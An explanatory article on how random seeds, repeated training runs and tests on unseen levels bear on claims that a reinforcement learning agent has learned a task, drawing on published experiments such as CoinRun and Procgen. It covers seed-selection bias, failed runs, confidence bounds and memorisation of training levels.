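# Generalisation across random seeds as evidence that a reinforcement learning agent has learned a task

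## What is a random seed, and what does it mean to say that an agent learned a task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a simulated one such as a game or a maze, and receives a numerical reward when it reaches the outcome its designers want. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. An episode is a single attempt that ends in success, in failure or at a time limit, and its return is the total reward the agent receives during it. A run is one complete execution of training, which starts from a fresh network and ends with one trained policy. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at any point during a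 run. The training procedure is everything that shapes the outcome of a run: the algorithm, the network's design, the settings, the reward, the levels the agent practises on and the amount of practice.

Researchers often say that an agent has learned a task when several runs succeed under different random seeds. How strongly those runs support the claim depends on which seeds the researchers varied and what they mean by "learned".

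### What a seed fixes

Training involves randomness at many points. Computers generate it with a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that expands one starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so an experimenter who sets the seed can repeat a "random" process exactly. A larger seed doesn't make the task harder or the sequence more random.

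*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the sources of randomness in deep Q-learning, a widely used algorithm in which a network estimates the value of each action. The environment may be random, the agent explores by taking random actions, the network learns from random samples of stored experience, and do-nothing actions add more randomness. The implementation uses separate random number generators for exploration, sampling and do-nothing actions, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. Often, though, a single training seed sets all such random choices and the network's initial weights.

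Small differences at the start can grow because an agent produces its own training data. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, liken differences in the initial weights to nature and differences in the experience that follows to nurture. An agent whose first random steps happen to reach the goal has a reward to learn from, while another with the same algorithm and settings may wander for a long time without one.

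### Three seeds in one maze

The small maze agents that Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained on a laptop in *Memory or a Clock?* illustrate the separate places where seeds enter. Each maze is a 7×7 grid with walls, a red ball and a green key. The agent's only input is the type and colour of the contents of each cell in the 5×5 patch in front of it. An episode succeeds if the agent picks up the red ball within 32 steps, and the reward is larger for an earlier success. Random actions succeed on roughly 15% of the mazes.

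The training seed fixes the initial weights, the order in which the agent sees the training mazes, and the random draws used to select its actions during training. Each training seed produces one run, and so one trained policy. In Reveron-Fonseca's set-up, repeating a run with the same training seed reproduces the weights bit for bit.

The level seed is the number a generator uses to build one maze. It determines where the walls stand and where the agent, ball and key start. Reveron-Fonseca used 64 level seeds for training, 32 others for monitoring progress and 64 more for the reported score, and removed duplicate layouts. In some environments, the seed is the only way to specify a level. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that experimenters can request a level from Procgen, a suite of generated video games, only by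 its seed.

The evaluation seed fixes the random draws that select the agent's actions when it is tested after training, along with any randomness in the environment. The maze agent's policy gives a probability for each action, and the test program draws actions from those probabilities, so the same weights in the same maze can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. To see how much this randomness matters, Reveron-Fonseca froze every checkpoint and ran it three more times on each maze with new seeds.

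The distinction between a level seed and an evaluation seed is partly a convention. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that one could in theory treat every random seed of a noisy environment as a separate level. The survey instead uses the term "level" only for what the experimenter deliberately varies. In a maze with slippery floors, the level seed would determine the floor plan, and the evaluation seed would determine when the agent slips.

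Papers use the phrase "training seeds" in two senses. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) use it for the starting conditions on which a policy trains, as opposed to 100 "test seeds" that it never trains on. They vary the number of training seeds from 1 to 100 in several tasks and average each result over 5 runs, so "ten training seeds" means that each of five policies trained from ten starting conditions. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation*, agents train on 512 levels and the error bars cover "3 training seeds", which are three repeated runs. *ALER* (2026) likewise reports training each model with three training seeds. A sentence like "the agent succeeded on all ten training seeds" may therefore mean that ten separately trained policies succeeded, or that one policy succeeded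 on ten levels. If a paper also reports a matching set of "test seeds", its training seeds are usually levels.

### The score as a function of three seeds

Three numbers identify any test episode of the maze agent. Write Y(s, m, e) for the score of the policy from training seed s, on level m, with evaluation seed e. For the maze agent Y is 1 if it gets the ball and 0 if it does not. (Reveron-Fonseca indexes scores in the same three ways.) The training procedure stays constant throughout; a different learning rate or a different set of training mazes would define a different Y. The success rate of one run over M levels and E evaluation seeds is then the average

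$$\bar{Y}(s) = \frac{1}{M E} \sum_{m} \sum_{e} Y(s, m, e)$$

and the generalisation gap of that run is this average on the training levels minus the same average on levels the agent never trained on. The common kinds of test differ in which of the three arguments moves.

| Test | Training seed s | Level m | Evaluation seed e | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | fixed | fixed | fixed | whether the software is deterministic |
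| Replay of one checkpoint on one level | fixed | fixed | varied | evaluation noise |
| Score of one run | fixed | varied within one set | one or more per level | success rate of one policy |
| Test on unseen levels | fixed | training set, then a new set | one or more per level | generalisation gap of one policy |
| Repeated training | varied | same set for every run | one or more per level | spread among the policies that one procedure yields |
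| Crossed design | varied | varied | varied | how much each source contributes to differences in score |

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure variation across training runs separately from variation across repeated plays of one fixed policy, using different metrics for each. They add that an experimenter can hold a given factor constant or let it vary, depending on the question. The experimenter needs to state this choice because, if every new run also gets new test mazes, a difference between two runs may come from the policies or from the mazes, and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

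A training procedure generalises across training seeds if it produces a good policy each time it is run with a different seed. An individual policy can't be tested on a new training seed, because the seed only affects the training that produces the policy. It can be tested on unseen levels, so success on those levels is a property of the policy itself.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The agent learned the task" can make a claim about a policy, about a procedure, or about what the policy learned.

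The *policy claim* is that this particular policy performs well. The evidence for it comes from one value of s and many values of m and e. Testing on more levels shows whether the policy succeeds beyond a few easy mazes, and using more evaluation seeds shows whether its success was due to lucky draws. This evidence is enough for somebody who only wants one working checkpoint, even if nine other training runs failed, provided that the checkpoint scores highly again on a fresh test.

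The *procedure claim* is that the training procedure reliably yields policies that perform well. Testing it requires varying the training seed. To explain the difference, Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a single laboratory rat in a maze, and an algorithm with chosen settings to a subspecies, which produces many individuals. Watching one rat is not enough to describe the abilities of its subspecies. Evaluation seeds and levels matter to this claim only because comparing runs requires a trustworthy score for each one.

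The *task claim* is that the policy learned the intended task, which for the maze agent is to fetch the ball. In every maze the ball is red and the only other object is a green key, so a policy that goes to red objects and a policy that goes to balls can earn the same scores for every s, m and e. Testing on fresh level seeds rules out some unwanted solutions, such as a memorised route for each of the 64 training mazes, but it cannot show whether the policy follows colour or shape, because the generator always makes the ball red and the key green. That would take an out-of-distribution test, one under conditions that training did not cover, such as a maze with a red key and a green ball. If the agent competently fetched the key there, researchers would call this goal misgeneralisation.

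Suppose that training seeds 7 and 19 produce policies that solve 56 and 54 of the 64 test mazes, while seed 31 produces one that solves 9, about as many as random actions would. The policy claim is then plausible for two of the three policies. The strong form of the procedure claim is false, but the procedure does sometimes work. If the policy from seed 31 had also solved 56 mazes, the procedure claim would have more support. The task claim would have hardly any more, because all three runs had the same reward and the same coincidence of red with ball.

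### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have older terms for the gap between a good score and a real ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does, and traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface.

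An agent can perform well without competence, or perform badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. In the maze, a policy that chases anything red gets full marks, while one that would reach the ball on step 33 scores zero because of the time limit. In the seed notation, Y records performance. Competence is a capacity that should also show when conditions change but the task stays the same.

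Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They work mainly with language models, but two of their decisions also apply to seeds in reinforcement learning. First, they identify a model by its architecture and weights, so the policies trained with seeds 7 and 19 are two different models. Reliability is then a property of one set of weights across many occasions, which repeated training does not directly test. Second, they treat the random seed used to draw a model's outputs as a background condition of the test rather than part of the model, so a capability should not depend heavily on the evaluation seed.

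The word "would" extends their definition to cases that no tester has recorded. Harding and Sharadin add that a test has to resemble the ability it is meant to measure. A man's success at spotting forged Yuan dynasty vases is evidence about his ability to spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. Similarly, an agent's success in mazes with red balls is evidence about a general ability to fetch balls only to the extent that those mazes resemble the other settings in which it might fetch them.

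*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) also uses mazes to make this point. Burden defines performance as a system's expected result on one instance of a task, which in the notation above is the average of Y over evaluation seeds with s and m fixed. He defines capabilities as hidden factors that explain why performance is high on some instances and low on others, and an evaluator has to infer them from that pattern. Two systems that both score 99% may differ in capability if the test was too easy to separate them.

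Burden defends the term "competence" against the objection that it names something invisible and serves no purpose. Science uses such constructs all the time, Burden argues, including gravity, and they are justified partly by their ability to predict future results. On that reading, to call the maze agent competent at fetching balls is to predict what it will do in mazes nobody has tried, including those where the ball is green. Scores from mazes with red balls can support that prediction only if there is also some reason to think that the colour makes no difference.

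## What do several training runs show that one run does not?

One successful training run does not show how often the same procedure would produce a good policy. Repeating the procedure with new training seeds gives an estimate, though a rougher one than "all five seeds succeeded" suggests. Someone who needs only one working policy may not need this estimate.

### Ten runs of one algorithm

Much of the field's concern about seeds goes back to an experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017). Henderson and colleagues trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged animal that earns reward by running forward. They used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, and did ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. They then split the runs at random into two groups of five and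 plotted each group's average return over the course of training.

The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A two-sample t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread within each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is meant to be the probability of a gap at least this large when there is no real difference between the groups, and these groups differed only in their random seeds.

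Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), an overlapping team, had published the same result a month earlier in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, along with a less dramatic one. When ten TRPO runs on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, were split into two groups, the difference between the groups was not significant (t = 2.22, p = 0.18).

The HalfCheetah p-value of 0.0016 also makes the split look rarer than it could have been. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided division comes up in 0.8% of random splits, about five times as often as the p-value implies. The published figures are averages of tests along the whole training curve, and all the points on a curve come from the same few runs. The experiment does show that an average of five runs can mislead badly, but it doesn't estimate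 how often that happens.

A blog post by the Flowers team, a research group, demonstrates the same problem. It compares "Algo1" with "Algo2" on HalfCheetah, with five runs each, and finds a significant difference (p = 0.031), even though both are the same code for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another algorithm for controlling movement.

*GzDRL* (2026), a training system built on the robot simulator Gazebo, allows a cleaner test of the seed's influence because its simulation repeats exactly. Five runs of a hovering task with the same training seed produced identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different training seeds spread widely. The hardware, settings, environment seed and test episodes were the same throughout, so the training seed alone was enough to cause the spread. Five repeats under one seed on a system like this therefore count as one run.

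### Reporting the best run

If runs differ this much, a researcher can improve a reported result simply by choosing which run to report. Suppose that the scores of a procedure's runs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of n runs then has an expected score of μ + c<sub>n</sub>σ, where

$$c_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

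Here x is a run's distance from the mean in standard deviations, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at that point, and Φ(x) is the share of runs that score lower. The factor Φ(x)<sup>n−1</sup> is the probability that all the other runs fall below x. The value of c<sub>n</sub> is about 0.85 for three runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten, so the best run looks better as n grows even though the procedure stays the same.

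The bias from reporting only the best run can be large enough to reverse a ranking. The Flowers team also compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds it to the network's parameters. Over five runs each, the first averaged 3,523 with a standard deviation of 1,341, and the second averaged 4,905. If the first version's scores were normally distributed with that mean and standard deviation, its best run out of five would average about 5,080. Comparing the first version's best run with the second's average would therefore probably rank them in the wrong order.

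Some well-known papers have used a milder form of selection, averaging over only their best few runs. Henderson and colleagues list how many runs seven papers reported, and the entry for one is "top-5" and for another "top-2, top-3". Such averages are still biased upward. If scores are normally distributed, the best five of ten runs average about 0.74 standard deviations above the procedure's mean. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), the paper version of the Flowers post, describes all the papers in the list as using five seeds or fewer, though one entry reads "3-9". Islam and colleagues note that several codebases contain a routine that searches for the best seed.

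*Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who choose among seeds can run into the multiple comparisons problem without knowing it. The highest of many noisy results tends to be high partly because of luck.

The effect is stronger for a task that an agent either learns or fails to learn. If a procedure succeeds in 30% of its runs, the probability of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. In ten runs it is 97%. Even a procedure that usually fails is therefore likely to lead to a report that "the agent solved the maze" if the report omits the number of attempts.

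Luck in testing adds a second bias. If five policies each succeed in exactly 80% of mazes, and each is tested on its own 64 mazes, their measured success rates will have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The highest of the five will average about 86%, even though that policy is no better than the others. Testing the chosen policy on new mazes removes this bias, because those mazes played no part in the choice. It doesn't remove the bias from choosing among policies that really differ, since the best policy will still score better than a typical run.

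Henderson and colleagues allow one exception, where seed selection is explicitly part of the algorithm. A team may state that its procedure is to train five policies, test them all and keep the best. The best policy's score on a fresh test is then a fair result for one execution of that procedure, which requires five times as much training as a single policy. To find out how reliable the procedure is, the team would have to repeat all of it, with five new policies each time.

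### When the average describes no agent

Reporting the mean of all the runs avoids selecting among them, but it can hide differences between them. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with deep Q-learning on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent loses a point for every step it takes. The mean final return was about −425, but the distribution had two peaks, with most agents scoring about −450 and a smaller group about −250. If every agent had scored exactly −450 or −250, a mean of −425 would put one in eight in the better group.

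*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) plots the distribution of deep Q-learning results on several small problems, using 250 runs for each curve. Many of the curves have two peaks or a long tail on one side, and their shape changes with the problem and the learning rate. On Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, three runs at one learning rate would most likely all come from the high peak. A researcher who saw only those runs would report a good mean and miss the algorithm's instability.

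Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, documented runs that never start to learn. They trained 40 agents on each of five tasks, for 1,000 episodes each, to control simulated bodies from camera images. On a task where a two-legged figure has to walk, several runs had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of those made none in the next 500 either. The remaining runs differed fairly little from one another. In a set of ten runs on this task, the mean return was 769 and the standard deviation was 350. The highest possible return is 1,000, so a run one standard deviation above the mean would have an impossible score. A mean with an error bar is a poor summary of such results, and the bell-curve figures for the best run don't apply either. A researcher who plots each run separately will see the two groups immediately.

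Bjorck and colleagues tested whether the failed runs were due to an unlucky starting network or unlucky early experience. They started pairs of runs from the same initial network and the same first experience, with all later randomness independent. The scores within a pair had almost no correlation, so a researcher could not have predicted which runs would fail by inspecting their initial weights.

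The failures were traced to the way the network produces actions. Its raw output passes through a function that levels off at −1 and 1. When the raw output is very large, the action sits at its limit and a small change in the weights hardly alters it, so training gets almost no signal about how to adjust them. All the walking runs seemed to begin in this state. Most escaped, some of them late, but a few never did. Rescaling the values in the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed size prevented the problem, and together with other changes it cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by a factor of more than three.

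The share of runs that succeed depends on the whole training procedure, including small details of the network, and a researcher can improve it. It also depends on the training budget, because a run that learns late may count as a failure if training stops at episode 500 but as a success if it continues to episode 1,000. If the researcher changes the procedure, the old runs are no longer direct evidence about the new success rate.

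Rare failures are easy to miss. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of deep Q-learning runs did very badly on PuddleWorld, where an agent has to reach a goal and stay out of puddles. The probability that ten runs include no such failure is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. In their example, none of the ten runs failed this way, so performance appeared high and steady, and four of the confidence intervals computed from those runs did not contain the true mean.

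Some common summaries of results make such failures harder to see. One is the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Its designers meant it for averages over many games, some trivial and some nearly impossible. Applied to the runs of one procedure on one task, it discards the failures. Patterson and colleagues object to this use because the failures are part of how deep Q-learning behaves. In Lunar Lander, some of their agents flew off into space, and in a task with a cliff, a few learned to jump over the edge immediately.

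A time limit on episodes can have a similar effect. On Mountain Car, an agent that never gets out of the valley scores −200 if the episode stops at 200 steps and −10,000 if it stops at 10,000. Patterson and colleagues show that the shorter limit makes another algorithm look better and more consistent.

### What five successes in five runs support

Where runs either succeed or fail, the share of successful runs is a more informative summary than the mean score. Call the procedure's true probability of success q. It is the share of runs that would succeed if somebody repeated the training indefinitely, by whatever rule the researcher uses to count a run as a success. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is q<sup>n</sup>. To get a lower bound with 95% confidence, one looks for the value of q at which an unbroken string of successes would have a probability of only 5%:

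$$q^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For five runs, this gives 0.05<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 55%. A procedure that fails nearly half the time will therefore succeed in all five runs about one time in twenty.

| Runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on the share of runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
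| 59 | 95% |

The bound is a lower limit rather than a best guess. After five successes the true share may well be 95% or higher, and experience with similar procedures may be a good reason to think so, but the five runs alone don't rule out 60%. A single failure weakens the result considerably, since four successes in five runs give a lower bound of about 34%. To support a claim of 90% with one failure, a researcher needs 46 runs instead of 29.

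The same arithmetic works for scores other than success or failure. After 29 runs, one can be 95% confident that at least 90% of future runs would score no lower than the worst of the 29. This is a one-sided tolerance interval, a range that covers a stated share of individual results. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for describing how much agents vary, and contrast them with confidence intervals for the mean, which are far more common in the literature. With more runs, a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards a point, while a tolerance interval settles at the actual spread among agents and so stays wide if the procedure is erratic.

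All these bounds assume that the runs are independent draws from the same procedure. The Flowers team call independence a reasonable assumption in reinforcement learning, and it usually is for runs with separate seeds. The common choice of seeds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is fine as long as nobody picked them for their results. The assumption fails if a researcher replaces a disappointing run with a new one, or keeps adding runs and stops after a lucky streak. It also fails, less visibly, if the researcher tunes the learning rate until five particular seeds work and then counts those runs as evidence. Running new seeds after tuning avoids that problem.

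A training run can be left out of the results if the computer crashed halfway through, because that reason has nothing to do with the run's score, but a run in which the agent never learned still counts. Animal researchers sometimes exclude animals that perform badly, and Patterson and colleagues explain that these researchers can do so because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Nobody has comparable knowledge about failed training runs.

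The runs are also independent only given what the training procedure holds fixed. If all 29 runs trained on the same 64 mazes, the bound applies only to training on those mazes. A different set of 64 might give a different success rate, and running more seeds on the original set would not reveal this.

### What researchers report

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity tasks such as detecting intrusions or defending a network. They found no discussion of repeated training runs or of the variation between runs in 38 papers (57.6%). Another 6 partly addressed this, and 22 (a third) used several runs and analysed the variation.

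The review selected these papers from 1,603 search results, keeping those that were on topic and either came from leading venues or had more than ten citations a year. Two reviewers judged each paper independently and gave it the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, so the count of 38 is, if anything, lenient. The count reflects only what the papers report, and a team may have trained several agents and mentioned only one. Even then, readers can't tell whether the published run was typical or the best. The figures come from a single field of application, so they can't be taken to represent reinforcement learning as a whole.

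McFadden and colleagues advise at least 5 runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Even the minimum would improve on current practice in their field. Five runs are enough to expose a training procedure that fails half the time, since all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. They are a weak test for a failure rate of one in ten, because they would show no failure 59% of the time.

Even 20 runs can leave wide uncertainty. In one experiment, researchers retrained an agent that looks for a common type of security hole in websites, and it found 75.2% of the holes on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 59.4% to 90.9%. A single run could easily have made the same method look excellent or mediocre.

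### When one run is enough

Patterson and colleagues begin their guide with a single agent that learns a nearly optimal route through a small maze, and then ask whether they just got lucky. Luck in training does not undermine a claim about that particular agent, because its final weights determine how it behaves in the next maze, even if lucky early exploration produced them. Luck in testing can undermine the claim, and the remedy is more testing.

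Testing also takes much less computing than training. The formula for a string of successes applies to the episodes of one policy as well as to runs of a training procedure. If a policy succeeds in 299 out of 299 fresh mazes, its success rate on mazes from that generator is at least 99%, with 95% confidence. For a small maze agent, running 299 test episodes takes trivial computing. Supporting the equivalent claim about its training procedure would require 299 complete training runs, all successful.

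One run can show that a training procedure can produce a competent policy, and failures under other seeds do not change that. One success is also enough to refute the claim that a certain type of network could never solve the task. Patterson and colleagues classify this kind of work as demonstration, as distinct from scientific study, and give the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that showed what reinforcement learning could do. They consider both valuable but warn against confusing them.

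The existence claim is the one that matters when a team deploys a single checkpoint, because every user gets a copy of the same weights and no one uses the policies that other seeds would have produced. This limits one of the arguments for repeated runs in *SoK*. McFadden and colleagues write that agents which do worse on average than promised expose end users to unnecessary risk. This holds if each organisation trains a new agent to defend its own network, because each agent then comes from a separate training run. If the organisations all install one tested checkpoint, their risk depends on that checkpoint and on how closely the tests matched their networks.

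Anyone who plans to train again needs a reliability claim. A team may retrain its agent every month as conditions change, publish a method for others to use, or argue that one algorithm is better than another. In each case, the old policy's excellent test results are weak evidence of how well the next one will perform. One failed run is also a poor reason to abandon a method that may succeed nine times out of ten. Developers of large language models often have only one full training run to go on, because a second would cost too much.

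When a policy has had little testing, failures under other seeds are some reason to doubt it. Suppose a short test passes every competent policy and also, by luck, 5% of incompetent ones. If nine out of ten training runs yield a competent policy, a policy that passes has a 99% probability of being competent. If only one run in ten does, the probability is 69%, because there are many more incompetent policies that could pass by luck. Passing a second, independent test of the same kind raises it to 98%. A team can rely on the one success out of ten runs, but should test it harder than a policy from a procedure that nearly always works.

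## Is success on unseen levels the same as success across training runs?

Success on unseen levels is different from success across training runs, and each needs its own test. An agent may succeed on its training levels under every training seed and still fail on new levels every time, because each run can memorise the levels it trained on. It is also possible for one policy to solve thousands of new levels even though most runs of the same training procedure would fail.

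### The generalisation gap

In *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of their survey of zero-shot generalisation, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues treat an environment as a collection of levels, each specified by a context. The context may be a level seed or a list of settings such as gravity and friction. It stays the same throughout an episode, and a probability distribution over contexts determines how often each level comes up.

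To test a policy π, an experimenter chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. If R(π, C) is the policy's average return over levels from the set C, then

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

If the gap is measured in success rates instead of returns, a policy that solves 95% of its training mazes and 60% of new ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. A small gap doesn't mean the policy is successful, since one that solves only 10% of both the training mazes and the new ones has no gap. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods by their test performance on specific kinds of problem instead, but for a different reason. They doubt that any general measure of progress in generalisation exists.

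### How an agent memorises levels

The crudest way to memorise a level is to search for a sequence of actions that scores well and then replay it, ignoring the screen. This works if the same actions always have the same effects. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) note in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Brute, a program of this type, once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

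A neural network can memorise more flexibly. Suppose an arrangement of walls occurs in only one of the maze agent's 64 training mazes. The network can use that arrangement to identify the maze and turn left, because the ball in that maze is to the left. In a new maze with the same arrangement, the ball may be to the right. Nothing in training discourages this habit, and a remembered route may even earn more reward than a real search because it wastes no steps on looking around.

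Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much a network can store in this way. Their agents moved through small mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones, and could earn at most 2.1 per episode. In one version of the training mazes, each object's reward changed sign with a probability of one half, and the maze's number determined which signs changed. The same object could be good in one maze and bad in another, so no general rule could help. With 1,000 such mazes, the three best agents still averaged 2.0. With 10,000, they averaged 1.2 or 1.3, depending on the type of network. On test mazes with the ordinary rewards, all these agents averaged below zero.

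Ordinary rewards did not prevent memorisation when the training set was small. Agents trained on ten mazes reached the maximum of 2.1 on those mazes but averaged −0.6 or −0.1 on new ones. Agents trained on 10,000 mazes also scored 2.1 in training, but averaged 1.9 or 2.1 on new ones. Because the training scores were identical, it was impossible to tell from them which agents had learned something that carried over. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) found that policies trained on a single level of a Zelda game came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others.

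Adding randomness to the test does not reliably expose memorisation. One common method is "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. This defeats Brute, because its stored sequence of actions soon goes wrong. But when Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tried sticky actions on agents that had memorised their training mazes, scores on those mazes stayed high. Random starting positions also made little difference. A network that recognises a maze can return to the route after a small disturbance. Testing a policy under many evaluation seeds on its training levels can therefore miss memorisation completely.

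### How many training levels are enough?

Several experiments have measured how the gap shrinks as the training set grows, and the number of levels needed varies widely. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau found that about ten starting conditions were enough for Acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing itself up. Five box positions were enough when a simulated arm had to throw a ball into a box. But when they put five boxes in the scene and gave the agent a number that identified the right one, a gap remained even with 100 training seeds.

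With only one training seed, the five-box agent improved slightly on the test seeds at first, then got worse as training continued. Longer training can therefore raise the training score while making the policy worse on test seeds.

The best-known measurements come from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs past obstacles to a coin at the far right of the level. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply. They ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time, and scored each final agent over 10,000 episodes. They compared a simple three-layer network with a deeper one. These are some of the average percentages of levels solved.

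| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the five runs of the three-layer network had almost the same training score, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. All five had succeeded in training by any reasonable threshold, but on average they failed a third of the new levels. Ranking this network's agents by training score also almost reverses their ranking on new levels, with the agents trained on 100 levels scoring highest in training and lowest on new levels.

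OpenAI, where Cobbe and colleagues worked, reports in its summary of the experiment that the agent with unlimited levels saw roughly 2 million of them, each once. At that rate an agent with 100 training levels gets about 20,000 attempts at each, and one with 16,000 gets about 125. (The summary itself puts the range at thousands to millions of attempts, which is hard to square with its own total.)

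Agents needed even more training levels to generalise in mazes. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents in random mazes up to 25 cells wide, where the agent sees only a 9×9 patch around itself. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them and 87.5% of new ones. With 128,000 training mazes, the gap between training and new mazes disappeared.

Far fewer levels were enough in NetHack, a game that builds a new dungeon from each seed. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) trained agents on limited sets of seeds and tested them on 100 others. Test performance rose steadily with the number of training seeds, and the gap between training and test performance became narrow at about 1,000 seeds, both for the game's score and for the task of finding the staircase down.

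Küttler and colleagues conclude that this much variation makes memorisation infeasible. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, since the agents with randomised rewards had memorised 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. NetHack's dungeons may well be harder to memorise, because they contain much more detail and many random events. But while a narrow gap shows that these agents learned something that works in new dungeons, it doesn't show that memorising the old ones was impossible.

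Researchers therefore have to measure the generalisation gap in each new environment, because they can't infer it from the number of training levels. With one thousand levels, the gap was narrow in NetHack but 13 points in CoinRun, even with the deeper network.

### A gap needs a reference point

Tests on unseen levels have since become routine on Procgen, the suite of generated games that followed CoinRun. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes training on 200 levels and testing on others as the standard protocol. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, examined the released code of twelve Procgen projects and found that eleven of them included such a test.

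How to interpret the result is less settled. Keshari argues that researchers should compare the returns on both training levels and new levels with the return of an agent that acts at random on the same levels. He trained agents on eight of the games. After 8 million steps, the gap was 1.55 in miner and 1.54 in heist. On new levels, the miner policies averaged 5.93, about five times the 1.17 of random play, and all six runs beat random play. The heist policies averaged 2.88, while random play earned 3.15. The gaps were nearly equal even though the miner agents had learned something transferable and the heist agents had no detectable advantage over chance.

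Longer training widened the gap between training levels and new levels in heist, without measurably changing how well the agents did on new levels. In runs of 25 million steps, the average return was 6.94 on training levels, where random play averaged 3.54, and 3.00 on new levels. Heist gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so these agents completed about 69% of their training levels and 30% of new ones. Random play completed about 32% of the new ones.

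Keshari also changed the number of parallel environments between the shorter and longer runs, so training time may not be the only reason for the difference. His agents were fairly weak by Procgen standards. But he notes that the heist curve in the original Procgen paper also ends near the level of random play on unseen levels, which suggests that the failure isn't peculiar to his set-up. He also cautions that an agent can beat random play without being competent.

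Scores on unseen levels also depend on how the test program chooses actions. The miner scores above come from drawing each action from the policy's probabilities. When Keshari had the program always take the most probable action, the same six policies averaged 0.60 on the same levels, worse than random play. This may be because the agent repeats a failing route forever, where some randomness would eventually free it. A claim of success on unseen levels should state how the test program chose actions.

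### New levels of the same kind and of a new kind

The CoinRun, NetHack and Procgen agents were each tested on levels from the same generator as their training levels. Kirk and colleagues distinguish this from testing on a different distribution, as when a robot trains in simulation and then works in a real building.

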